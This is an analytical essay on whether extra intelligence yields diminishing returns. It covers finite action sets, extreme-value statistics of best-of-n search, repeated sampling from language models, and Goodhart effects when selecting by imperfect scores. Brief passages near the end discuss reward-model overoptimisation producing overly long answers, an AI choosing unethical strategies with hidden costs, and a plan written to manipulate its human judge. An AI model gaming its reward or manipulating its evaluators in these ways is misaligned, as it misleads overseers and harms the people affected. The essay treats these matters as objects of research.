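# When Extra Intelligence Stops Paying: Finite Actions, Narrow Channels and the Shape of Payoffs

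## The argument that a finite set of actions limits what intelligence can gain

Forecasters disagree about what will happen as artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable. Much of the disagreement is about the returns to intelligence, or how much more an agent achieves when it gets better at choosing what to do. An agent here is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person, a company or a program. The returns differ greatly between tasks. A genius does no better at tic-tac-toe than an attentive ten-year-old, but the stronger player usually wins at chess. Some writers suspect that much of the real world is closer to tic-tac-toe, at least for minds already at the human level. The simplest argument for that view starts from the observation that an agent can only do finitely many things.

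The question matters most to forecasts of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years or decades. If people already obtain most of what good decisions can obtain, a system far beyond human ability would gain little more, and the speed of takeoff would hardly matter. If people obtain only a small fraction, a modest lead in ability could become a large lead in results, and a fast takeoff would leave governments and companies very little time to react. A limit far above human results does not by itself make a takeoff fast, since a system may approach it slowly. Researchers use growth models of AI research to estimate that speed.

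### The argument in steps

The argument uses three terms. An agent's *action set* is everything it can do at a given moment with the tools, access and time it has. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes after each possible observation. The *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal.

1. The agent has finitely many actions, can make finitely many different observations, and acts for a finite number of steps. It therefore has finitely many policies.
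2. Each policy has an expected payoff, meaning its average over whatever chance may do. A finite list of numbers has a largest entry, so some policy is best.
3. No agent in that position, however intelligent, can expect more than the best policy pays.
4. Extra intelligence therefore soon adds little.

The first three steps are sound. They hold even if an agent chooses among policies at random, because the expected payoff of a random mixture is a weighted average of the policies' payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The payoff of the best policy is the *ceiling* of the task, and the gap between the ceiling and an agent's current payoff is the agent's *headroom*. Step 4 does not follow, because it is a claim about headroom, which steps 1 to 3 do not address.

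The argument does hold for some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe. The game has nine squares and at most 362,880 orders in which the players can fill them, and most people learn as children how never to lose. Two careful players always draw, so against a careful opponent an infinitely intelligent player would do no better than a child who has learned the game. This is *saturation*, the state in which more *search effort* (the number of candidate actions or plans that an agent generates and compares before it chooses) adds almost nothing to the payoff. Against an opponent who blunders, however, a player can still gain by guessing which traps will work.

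Another informal version of the argument, which appears in online debates about AI, involves a person in the woods whose only tool is a hatchet. The claim is that a hatchet has only so many uses, and infinite intelligence would not add to them. This is persuasive because only a few uses come to mind, such as chopping wood, building a shelter and perhaps making a spear. But the number of possible sequences of hatchet blows is enormous, and some of them produce new tools, which add to the set of possible actions.

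### Why a finite set can be too large to search

An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible action sequences. A computer testing a billion sequences per second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

How much intelligence gains depends on how payoffs are spread over the actions, which the finiteness of the set does not determine. Two tasks can share this set and the same maximum payoff but differ greatly in difficulty. In the first, half of all sequences have a payoff of 1 and the rest have a payoff of 0, so an agent that guesses blindly succeeds after two tries on average. In the second, only one sequence has a payoff of 1, as with a safe that has a 20-digit combination. Blind guessing at a billion tries per second would take about 1,600 years on average to open the safe, while a locksmith who can hear the mechanism might open it in an afternoon.

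The number of policies grows much faster when the agent can react to what it sees. If each action is followed by one of two observations, such as a light that turns red or green, a policy must specify an action for the first step, for each of the two situations at the second step, for each of the four at the third, and so on. Over 20 steps that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19 = 1,048,575 situations, with 10 choices in each, so there are 10 to the power 1,048,575 policies. In general, with *a* actions, *k* observations (at least two) and *T* steps, there are *a* to the power (*k*^*T* − 1)/(*k* − 1) policies. These numbers are all finite, but no physical computer could list the policies for even this small task one by one. However, the structure of a task often lets an agent find the best policy without listing them all.

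The glossary entry *Rich domain*, written for AI safety researchers, calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and if its known rules do not let us easily prove that some goal is out of reach. The examples run from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games to tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and finally the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go because a player at a real table can distract the opponent, bribe the referee or redraw a square, and the proof that nobody can force a win does not cover those moves.

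The entry also recommends that anyone who must contain an agent smarter than themselves flag every assumption that the agent has few options. This is a sensible rule for safety work, but it is weak evidence about how much a smarter agent could gain, because a space of options that nobody can search may still contain nothing much better than what people have found.

### Counting optimisation in bits

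Researchers often use *bits of optimisation* to measure how far an agent has narrowed the range of outcomes. Each bit is one halving of the range. For example, suppose a marble could be in any of the 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, so that the marble ends up in one of the four slots at the bottom. The range has halved twice, from 16 possibilities to 4, which is two bits.

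In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this measure for agents with preferences. It equals log2(1/p), where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. In an example from the post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that reaches the second best of eight outcomes has achieved log2(8/2) = 2 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, p is instead the probability of doing at least this well by default, so two bits mean that this probability was one in four.

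A finite action set also caps the number of bits an agent can achieve. Picking the single best of 10^20 equally likely sequences achieves about 66.4 bits, which is the maximum for that set. But bits measure only how an outcome ranks. Suppose eight equally likely outcomes have payoffs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1,000. An agent that picks the second best scores two bits and could still gain 993 units. If the highest payoff were 7.01 instead, the same choice would still score two bits, but the agent could gain only another 0.01. Judging whether more intelligence would be worthwhile therefore requires the payoffs as well as the bits.

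Bits also do not measure effort. An agent that samples blindly needs about 2^*n* tries to gain *n* bits, so each further bit doubles the work. Most practical methods need fewer tries. David Manheim notes in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019) that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a design in the direction that improves it most, is almost always far more efficient than testing random points. But gradient descent examines only one neighbourhood at a time, so it can settle on a good design while a much better one lies elsewhere. Two agents that spend equal effort on the same finite set can therefore end up at very different distances from the ceiling.

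### Four limits that people run together

"Diminishing returns to intelligence" can mean that the total gain has a ceiling, or that the marginal gain shrinks, so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Neither implies the other. For example, if the payoff of a search equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, the thousandth candidate adds only about 0.0014, but the payoff has no ceiling because each doubling of the number of candidates adds 1.

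Even when the chance of success has a ceiling, each point of accuracy can be worth more than the one before, right up to that ceiling. This happens in a 20-step plan that fails if any one step fails. Accuracy per step cannot exceed 100 per cent, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent lifts the plan's chance of success from 12 to 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent the chance is 82 per cent. An agent that cuts its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent can carry out plans about ten times as long with the same overall reliability. Someone who looked only at the accuracy scores would think the skill was nearly saturated and badly underestimate the value of further improvement.

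Sometimes more search makes things worse. Agents rarely observe the true payoff while they are choosing, so they select by a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it measures once someone selects on it. In Manheim's example, engineers cut a rocket's weight to make it cheaper, which works at first. If they cut too much, they weaken the structure, and they may not notice until the rocket meets conditions that their tests left out. He adds that a long search does not prove that an agent has gone too far, because the method may just be slow. An unusually extreme score is a better warning sign. Some failures need hardly any search, as when a person who wants more water in a cup pushes the cup up against a wall and breaks it. An agent misled by its proxy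 may have plenty of headroom but need a better measure.

The remaining limit comes from inputs other than intelligence. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once the planes have run out, more pilots do not help much. He proposes looking for the factors that likewise become scarce when intelligence is plentiful. The Brookings paper *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* models this idea as an economy with an intelligence sector and a physical sector that complement each other. It uses a standard production function with a parameter for how easily one input replaces the other.

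In one simple function of that family, output is *Y* = 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*), where *P* is physical capacity and *I* is intelligence. With both at 1, output is 1. Doubling intelligence raises output to 1.33, multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.82, and no amount of intelligence raises it above 2. Doubling physical capacity raises that limit to 4. The limit exists because the two inputs are poor substitutes for each other. It disappears in functions of the same family where intelligence can replace physical capacity easily enough, and economists who accept the mathematics can still disagree about which case describes the economy.

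Time can also be the scarce input. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Both improve through rounds of practice, but AlphaZero needed only a few hours while the cars took over two decades, because safety limited how much their makers could expand each round of driving. A more intelligent system might learn more from each mile, but it would still need real driving to learn from.

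### What sceptics add to the argument

Sceptics about superintelligence seldom rely on finiteness alone. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, treats intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", where the ball eventually becomes so close to a sphere that further work barely shows. He grants that clever people have not quite reached the bound and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, though he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. An upper bound is plausible, but the comparison gives no evidence that people are already close to it.

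In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that machines will far outperform people in relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many others, they think, chance causes some error that nobody can remove, and people already perform close to that limit. They also reject fast takeoff, but that conclusion does not depend on human performance being near the limit. They expect slow effects mainly because companies and institutions take decades to build and adopt applications, which they think would be true even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

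A slide from a talk by Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). He argues that most tasks are not like chess. Even if he is right, a smarter machine would be limited in writing and medical research for different reasons. Writing may have little room left for improvement if its limit is intrinsic, whereas medicine may have enormous room for improvement that can only be achieved through experiments. In that case, faster experiments would change the forecast.

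*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human expertise and reaches a more open conclusion. It accepts that prediction has real limits, but argues that AI could still improve substantially on human thought and that nobody can rule out a rapid rise. The latter claim is modest, because a rapid rise could be unlikely even if nobody can rule it out.

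Smith thinks large gains are possible even if Chollet is right about individual minds. Companies can build more machines and run many copies at once. AI can also gather the small unwritten tricks that make one factory better than another. Finally, he suggests that some parts of nature or society may follow regularities that are too intricate for any person to grasp or explain but that a machine could exploit. If so, he writes, Chollet is wrong, because even large groups of people with ordinary computers would fall well short of the machine.

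Smith began by asking why daily life and productivity had changed so little when AI had become so capable. Some people read this as a sign that more intelligence no longer brings gains. He also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions. A low limit on what intelligence can gain and a shortage of complementary inputs would both keep productivity flat, so we cannot tell from the productivity figures which is the cause.

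## Picking the best of many samples

The simplest way to search is to generate *n* candidates at random, score each one correctly and keep the best. A photographer who takes a hundred shots to get one good portrait works roughly this way. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest members of a sample, lets us calculate how much we gain from a longer search for a given distribution of payoffs.

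### Ten times more search under four distributions

The best of *n* independent draws is below a value *x* only if every draw is. If one draw falls below *x* with probability F(*x*), the best of *n* does so with probability F(*x*)^*n*. The mean of that distribution is the expected maximum, which the table lists for four cases. The normal distribution is the bell curve. The exponential distribution fits the waiting times between random events such as radioactive decays. Economists use the Pareto distribution for large fortunes because it has a heavy *tail*, meaning that extremely large values are comparatively common.

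| Distribution of payoffs | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Effect of ten times more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 | Closes about nine tenths of the remaining gap to 1 |
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | Adds 0.97, then 0.73 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | Adds about 2.3 each time |
| Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56 | Multiplies the payoff by a little over 3 |

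With uniform payoffs, an agent that has drawn 100 candidates has almost nothing left to gain. With normal payoffs, the best draw keeps improving, but very slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)^4 for samples of up to 100 million. It matches the normal row to within 0.01, and it grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of a logarithm. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of ten billion draws averages about 6.45 standard deviations, which is only double the result in the last column for ten million times as many draws.

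In the Pareto row, by contrast, going from 100 to 1,000 draws raises the average more than all the earlier draws combined. Rare lucky draws raise these averages a lot, however, and half of all searches with 1,000 draws end below 38.

Improvements are equally rare in all four cases. After *n* draws from any continuous distribution, the next draw is as likely as any earlier draw to be the largest so far, so it sets a new record with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The economist Charles Jones builds a theory of growth on a version of this result in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022).

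The size of the records depends on the distribution. With uniform payoffs, a draw that beats the current best lands on average halfway between it and 1. With normal payoffs, a draw that beats 3.24 does so by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. With exponential payoffs, the average improvement is 1 however high the current best is, so draw *n* + 1 adds 1/(*n* + 1) on average, and the expected maximum of *n* draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. With the Pareto payoffs in the table, a record is on average twice the old best. A researcher therefore can't predict how large the next breakthrough will be just from noticing that breakthroughs have become rare.

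We don't yet know which distribution describes real inventions. Jones treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients, so *N* ingredients allow 2^*N* recipes. The economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most combinations are bad, like chicken ice cream. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the quality of the best one grows in proportion to *N*. Steady growth in the number of ingredients can then sustain steady growth in the quality of the best recipe, even without a heavy tail. But someone has to evaluate the recipes, and there are about a million of them for 20 ingredients and a trillion for 40.

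Jones tests his theory on patents. An earlier model by Samuel Kortum assumed a Pareto tail, where records are large and a constant flow of them is enough for steady growth. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits that model. By 2019 the number was 186,000, which Jones reads as a sign that new ideas are small improvements drawn from a thinner tail. He acknowledges that changes in the law may have altered what counts as a patent, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The number of breakthrough patents, which such changes should affect less, also rose, but unevenly.

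### When the best option is already in the set

Of the distributions in the table, only the uniform has a highest possible value. Every finite set of options has a best one, but as an agent tests more of them, the best payoff it finds can keep rising for a very long time as if there were no limit. Suppose an agent has a million options, with payoffs drawn from one of the four distributions, and tests a thousand at random. With uniform payoffs, the best option it finds is on average 99.8 per cent of the way from an average option to the best of the million. The figure is about 67 per cent for normal payoffs, 48 per cent for exponential and 3 per cent for Pareto.

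An agent can often draw the same option more than once. Let *p* be the probability that a single draw produces the best option. The chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the agent finds the best option 63 per cent of the time with 1,000 draws and 99.3 per cent of the time with 5,000. Doubling the draws to 10,000 adds only 0.7 percentage points. The search has then saturated, and only a new option can raise the payoff much.

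If *p* is one in a billion, though, the 10,000 draws have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the best option. In either case, the agent would see its best result stay the same for thousands of draws. A long run without improvement shows that better options are rare under the current way of drawing, but they may still exist.

### Repeated sampling from language models

Language models are well suited to this kind of search. They choose each piece of text at random, with probabilities learned in training, so the same model gives different answers to the same question. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers exactly.

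Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from openly available models of the time. They used two sets of mathematics word problems, one set of formal proofs, one of programming contest problems, and SWE-bench Lite, in which models repair real software. To save money, they stopped at 250 answers per problem on SWE-bench Lite. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct. Researchers also call this pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of answers drawn per problem.

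Coverage rose a great deal with more attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. Google's small Gemma-2B model went from 0.02 per cent of the programming contest problems with one attempt to 7.1 per cent with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27 to 57 per cent on problems from the MATH dataset.

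In the mathematics tests, an answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key. Nobody has a key for a new problem, and choosing well without one is much harder. An answer can also match by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers by a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to a set of easier problems, and found that over 90 per cent used sound reasoning. They did not check Pythia's solutions in this way, so guesswork may explain part of its 57 per cent.

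They also found that many of the curves roughly follow *c* = exp(*ak*^*b*), where *c* is coverage and *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to each model and task, so over much of the range, each tenfold increase in draws adds a similar number of percentage points to coverage. The fit was poor in some cases, notably for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs.

### Where the power law comes from

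When coverage is high, this formula implies that the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of *k*. That is odd, because the chance of failure on any single problem is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially and so much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that the failure rate on each one falls exponentially, so the power law appears only in the average across problems.

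A test with three problems shows how this happens. If a model's chances of solving them are 1 in 2, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per draw, its expected coverage is 37 per cent after 10 draws, 70 per cent after 1,000 and almost exactly 100 per cent after 100,000. Each problem goes quickly from nearly always unsolved to nearly always solved, but after a different number of draws, so the average rises by about a third for every hundredfold increase in draws.

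Averaged over many problems, the steps form a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), and that under mild conditions no other density produces a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the law by substituting *z* = *pk*. The substitution shows that after *k* draws the problems whose outcome is still uncertain are mostly those with *p* near 1/*k*, because easier ones have already been solved and few of the harder ones have.

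The smaller the exponent *b*, the more draws it takes to make progress. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving the share of unsolved problems multiplies the number of draws needed by 2^(1/*b*), which is twice as many if the exponent is 1 but about ten times as many if it is 0.3. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100 per cent no matter how many draws it gets. None of the Pythia models solved a single programming contest problem in 10,000 draws, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

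A very small *p* is hard to distinguish from zero. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A single run solved 29 per cent of the problems in the three easier tiers, and all 32 together solved 46 per cent. Successive doublings of the number of runs added 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. From this trend, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50 per cent. It also picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, and every attempt failed.

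A model may still be able to solve a problem after failing it 132 times. Epoch AI considers a ten-step problem in which the model gets each step right half the time. The model would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts and need about 709 for an even chance of a solution, but Epoch AI would still count the problem as within reach. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that this limitation is general. If *p* is the chance of solving a given problem in one draw, then *n* draws per problem can reveal the averages of *p*, *p*^2 and so on up to *p*^*n*, but nothing more about the spread of difficulty, even with an unlimited supply of problems. Many different curves beyond *n* draws therefore fit the same data. Forecasters can fit a plausible distribution and extrapolate, as Schaeffer and colleagues do, but the forecast then depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

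### Better generators and more draws

An agent can also improve the generator, which produces the candidates. This shifts the whole distribution of candidates, whereas drawing more samples reaches further into the tail of the existing one.

Suppose payoffs are normally distributed and a better generator raises the mean by one standard deviation. The best of 10 draws from the new generator then averages 2.54 standard deviations above the old mean, slightly more than the best of 100 from the old one. About 50 new draws match 1,000 old ones, and about 24 million match ten billion, a more than 400-fold reduction. The more draws the agent was already taking, the larger this reduction is. But with the Pareto payoffs in the table, a generator that doubles every payoff has the same effect as taking about four times as many draws, however many the agent was already taking.

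Coverage curves show a similar trade between better models and more draws. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of draws, models from the same family traced similar S-shaped curves, shifted sideways. Within a family, switching to a better model was roughly like multiplying the number of draws by a constant. Which model covered more for the same amount of computation depended on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better than the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct on both sets of word problems and the formal proofs, but the larger model nearly always did better on programming contests. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 draws raised coverage on a hard set of geometry problems from 60.3 to 68.9 per cent, while switching to a larger generator raised coverage at 16 draws by only 2.8 points.

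A sideways shift cannot describe a generator that produces answers its predecessor never or almost never produced. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, in one run, solved 11 of those and four that no model had solved before. On the easier tiers, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 per cent of the rest, or about half overall. That is in line with or above the limit Epoch AI had estimated for any number of GPT-5 runs.

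Better training may not be the only reason. GPT-5.4 Pro could apparently look things up, since it seems to have found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work on one of the hardest problems. Among the models that Epoch AI pooled in 2025, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model solved. It was the only one with a web search tool, which gave it a larger set of actions and so raised the limit on what it could solve.

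Training can also make a model more likely to answer correctly on the first try but less likely to find a correct answer in a thousand tries. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers have a model generate many solutions, check them automatically, and adjust the model so that correct ones become more likely. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this method relies on repeated sampling. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training and concluded that the correct lines of reasoning were already present in the original models. On some problems, the original model could find a correct solution when the trained model could not.

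Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Average success on one draw rises from about 16 to 45 per cent, but coverage after 256 draws falls from 96 to 50 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the change in coverage at 256 draws alongside the single-draw score. The finding that training adds nothing new may not hold for later models or other training methods, but it shows why a single-draw score is a poor guide to what a model can solve with many draws.

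Newer models seem to make better use of a long search. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with up to 999 submissions per attempt on most of them. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved tasks more reliably. A model could revise its earlier answers and in some runs was told whether each one was correct, so the submissions were not independent draws. Spreading the budget over separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks such as software engineering, where each step changes the environment for the next.

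### Why curves on a fixed test flatten

Coverage on these tests cannot exceed 100 per cent, so every curve must eventually flatten, however much more a better search could achieve outside the tests. This flattening is therefore not evidence that the returns to intelligence are limited.

Faulty problems can lower the limit further. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 easier word problems within 10,000 samples, and the remaining problem had a wrong answer key. In the programming contest set, Brown and colleagues found that supposedly correct solutions failed the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check.

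The maximum score alone cannot explain why GPT-5's gains slowed at 46 per cent, and faulty problems may be part of the reason. In 2025 Epoch AI allowed for errors in a tenth of FrontierMath, but the corrected edition addressed errors in 42 per cent of all problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). However, not every error makes a problem unsolvable, and differences in difficulty would slow the gains even on a test without errors.

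The people who write a test choose that spread. If the three problems in the earlier example had success probabilities of 1 in 2, 1 in 3 and 1 in 4, the same model would almost always solve all three within 20 draws instead of needing tens of thousands. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may also level off because of the test's time limit or cap on turns, even though the model could have made use of more.

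Coverage also counts every problem equally, though in practice problems are rarely worth the same amount. If the hardest of 100 problems is worth as much as the other 99 together, solving it after the rest doubles the total payoff but raises coverage by only one percentage point.

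## Picking by an imperfect score

In most searches, the agent cannot observe each candidate's true payoff, so it picks the one with the highest proxy score. An employer with a hundred applicants, for example, cannot see how well each would do the job, so she hires the one with the highest interview score. The agent's gain depends on how closely the proxy score follows the true payoff.

### What a noisy score costs

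Suppose true payoffs and proxy scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A candidate's true payoff then equals ρ times its score plus a remainder that is independent of the score and averages zero. If we pick the highest-scoring of *n* candidates, the remainder still averages zero, so the expected true payoff is ρ times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws.

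With ρ = 0.5, the best-scoring of 10 candidates has an average true payoff of 0.77, and the best-scoring of 1,000 has 1.62, so searching 100 times as many candidates adds 0.85. Raising ρ to 0.8 while keeping 1,000 candidates adds another 0.97. Reaching the same payoff with ρ = 0.5 would take about five million candidates.

The winning score also tends to overestimate the payoff. Suppose the score is the true payoff plus independent noise with three times the variance, which makes ρ equal to 0.5. The top-scoring candidate of 1,000 has an average score of 6.48 but an average payoff of only 1.62. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule for normal payoffs and noise: the true payoff's share of the excess score equals its share of the variance, here one quarter. An agent that knows this can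 correct the overestimate by dividing every score by four, but the ranking stays the same, so it still picks the same candidate.

### One badly overrated option

A finite set of options allows a guarantee that needs no assumption about distributions. Suppose the score U of an option never differs from its true payoff V by more than ε. Let *b* be the option with the highest score and *a* the option with the highest true payoff. Then

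V(*b*) ≥ U(*b*) − ε ≥ U(*a*) − ε ≥ V(*a*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no option scores higher than *b*. The pick is therefore within 2ε of the best option, however many options there are. If no score is off by more than 3 points, the pick is at most 6 points worse than the best option.

This guarantee is weak because ε is the largest error anywhere in the set. Suppose an agent has a million options with payoffs from 0 to 100 and scores all of them correctly except for one worthless option, which it scores at 110. Then ε is 110, and the bound only guarantees a pick within 220 points of the best, even though no pick can be more than 100 points below it. An agent that scores the whole set will pick the worthless option. An agent that scores a random thousand will encounter it in only one search in a thousand. Underrating does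 much less damage, because an agent that scores the best option at 0 takes the second best.

A larger action set is more likely to contain an option whose score is a huge overestimate. If each option independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being overestimated this much, a set of 1,000 almost certainly contains no such option, while a set of ten million almost certainly contains at least one.

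The table shows how this affects a search among candidates with normally distributed payoffs. In the last column, the agent scores each candidate exactly right, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring it 10 standard deviations too high.

| Candidates | Perfect score | Normal error, ρ = 0.5 | Normal error, ρ = 0.8 | Rare large error, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
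| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 3.51 | 2.51 |

Of the three imperfect scores, the one with rare large errors has by far the highest correlation with true payoff, and it works very well for small searches. But at 1,000 candidates there is a 63 per cent chance that the agent has overrated at least one. If it has, it picks an overrated candidate, usually one with a mediocre true payoff. At 10,000 there are about ten overrated candidates, and their scores all contain the same error, so the agent in effect picks the best of those ten. It needs more than 50,000 candidates to get back to the payoff it had at 100. A high correlation across all candidates is therefore weak evidence that a score is good at picking out the best ones.

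*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) studies a commercial version of this problem. An AI system picks the business strategy with the highest estimated return, but a small share of strategies are unethical and carry a hidden cost, such as a later fine, that the estimate leaves out. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of picking an unethical strategy approaches certainty as the number of strategies grows, even if such strategies are rare. If returns follow a Pareto distribution, the chance levels off below certainty. Suppose 5 per cent of strategies are unethical and their apparent returns are 50 per cent more spread out than those of the others. The paper's formula then puts the limit at about 11 per cent for a Pareto exponent of 2 and 47 per cent for an exponent of 7, where the tail is thinner.

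An agent that is almost certain to pick a flawed strategy may still lose very little by it. If the hidden flaw never lowers a strategy's payoff by more than *C*, and the estimate has no other errors, then by the earlier proof the chosen strategy's payoff is within *C* of the best available.

### Heavy tails in the error

In Beale and colleagues' model, heavy-tailed returns help because the best strategy is often so far ahead that a modest hidden advantage doesn't change the winner. Heavy-tailed errors have the opposite effect.

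Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as the true payoff plus an error. Their agent accepts any option that scores above a threshold, and they ask what happens as the threshold rises without limit. They prove two results for errors that are independent of the true payoff:

- The expected true payoff of the accepted options rises without limit if the error has a thin enough tail and the true payoff has a finite mean but no upper bound. The tail is thin enough if the chance of an error above *t* + 1, divided by the chance of an error above *t*, goes to zero as *t* grows. Normal errors meet this condition.
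- The expected true payoff falls back to the average of all options, as if the agent had not selected at all, if the error has a heavy tail and the true payoff has a finite mean and a sufficiently thinner tail. The error must be *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge. The chance of a true payoff above *t* must also shrink faster than the chance of an error above *t*, by a factor of *t*^*p* for some *p* greater than 1.

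This is because very high scores usually arise in whichever way is least unlikely. With normal tails, each further unit of payoff or error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so the highest scores mostly come from options that combine a good payoff with a lucky error. With a heavy-tailed error, one enormous error is much more likely than any combination that needs an exceptional payoff.

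El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, reach similar conclusions by studying the correlation between score and payoff among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when stricter selection becomes useless and strong when it does harm. If the payoff is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected payoff rises as selection gets stricter and then stays exactly flat. If the error has a power-law tail instead, like the Pareto distribution, the expected payoff rises and then falls. If the payoff and the error are both normal, it keeps rising, though the score very slowly becomes less informative about differences within the top group.

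They also suggest a rule for heavy-tailed errors, which is to select no smaller a fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1). At ρ = 0.99 that is the top 14 per cent, and safely taking the top 1 per cent requires ρ = 0.99995. At ρ = 0.9, the employer should be no stricter than selecting from roughly the top half. The rule comes from an approximation for correlations very close to 1, so the figure for 0.9 is less reliable. The rule does not apply to normal errors, where an agent with ρ = 0.5 gains from ever stricter selection.

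"Harm" in these results means a fall from an earlier peak. If the error is independent of the payoff, selected options are still at least as good on average as random ones, because a higher payoff never lowers an option's chance of passing the threshold.

### When the error depends on the option

Independence is the condition most open to objection, and Kwa and colleagues write that it seems to fail in practice. A score is usually wrong about particular kinds of option. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model trained to score answers on a sample in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to score answers higher just for being longer, so a hard search for high scores finds answers that are far too long. Similarly, an expert who can judge ordinary research plans may be unable to judge one written to manipulate her.

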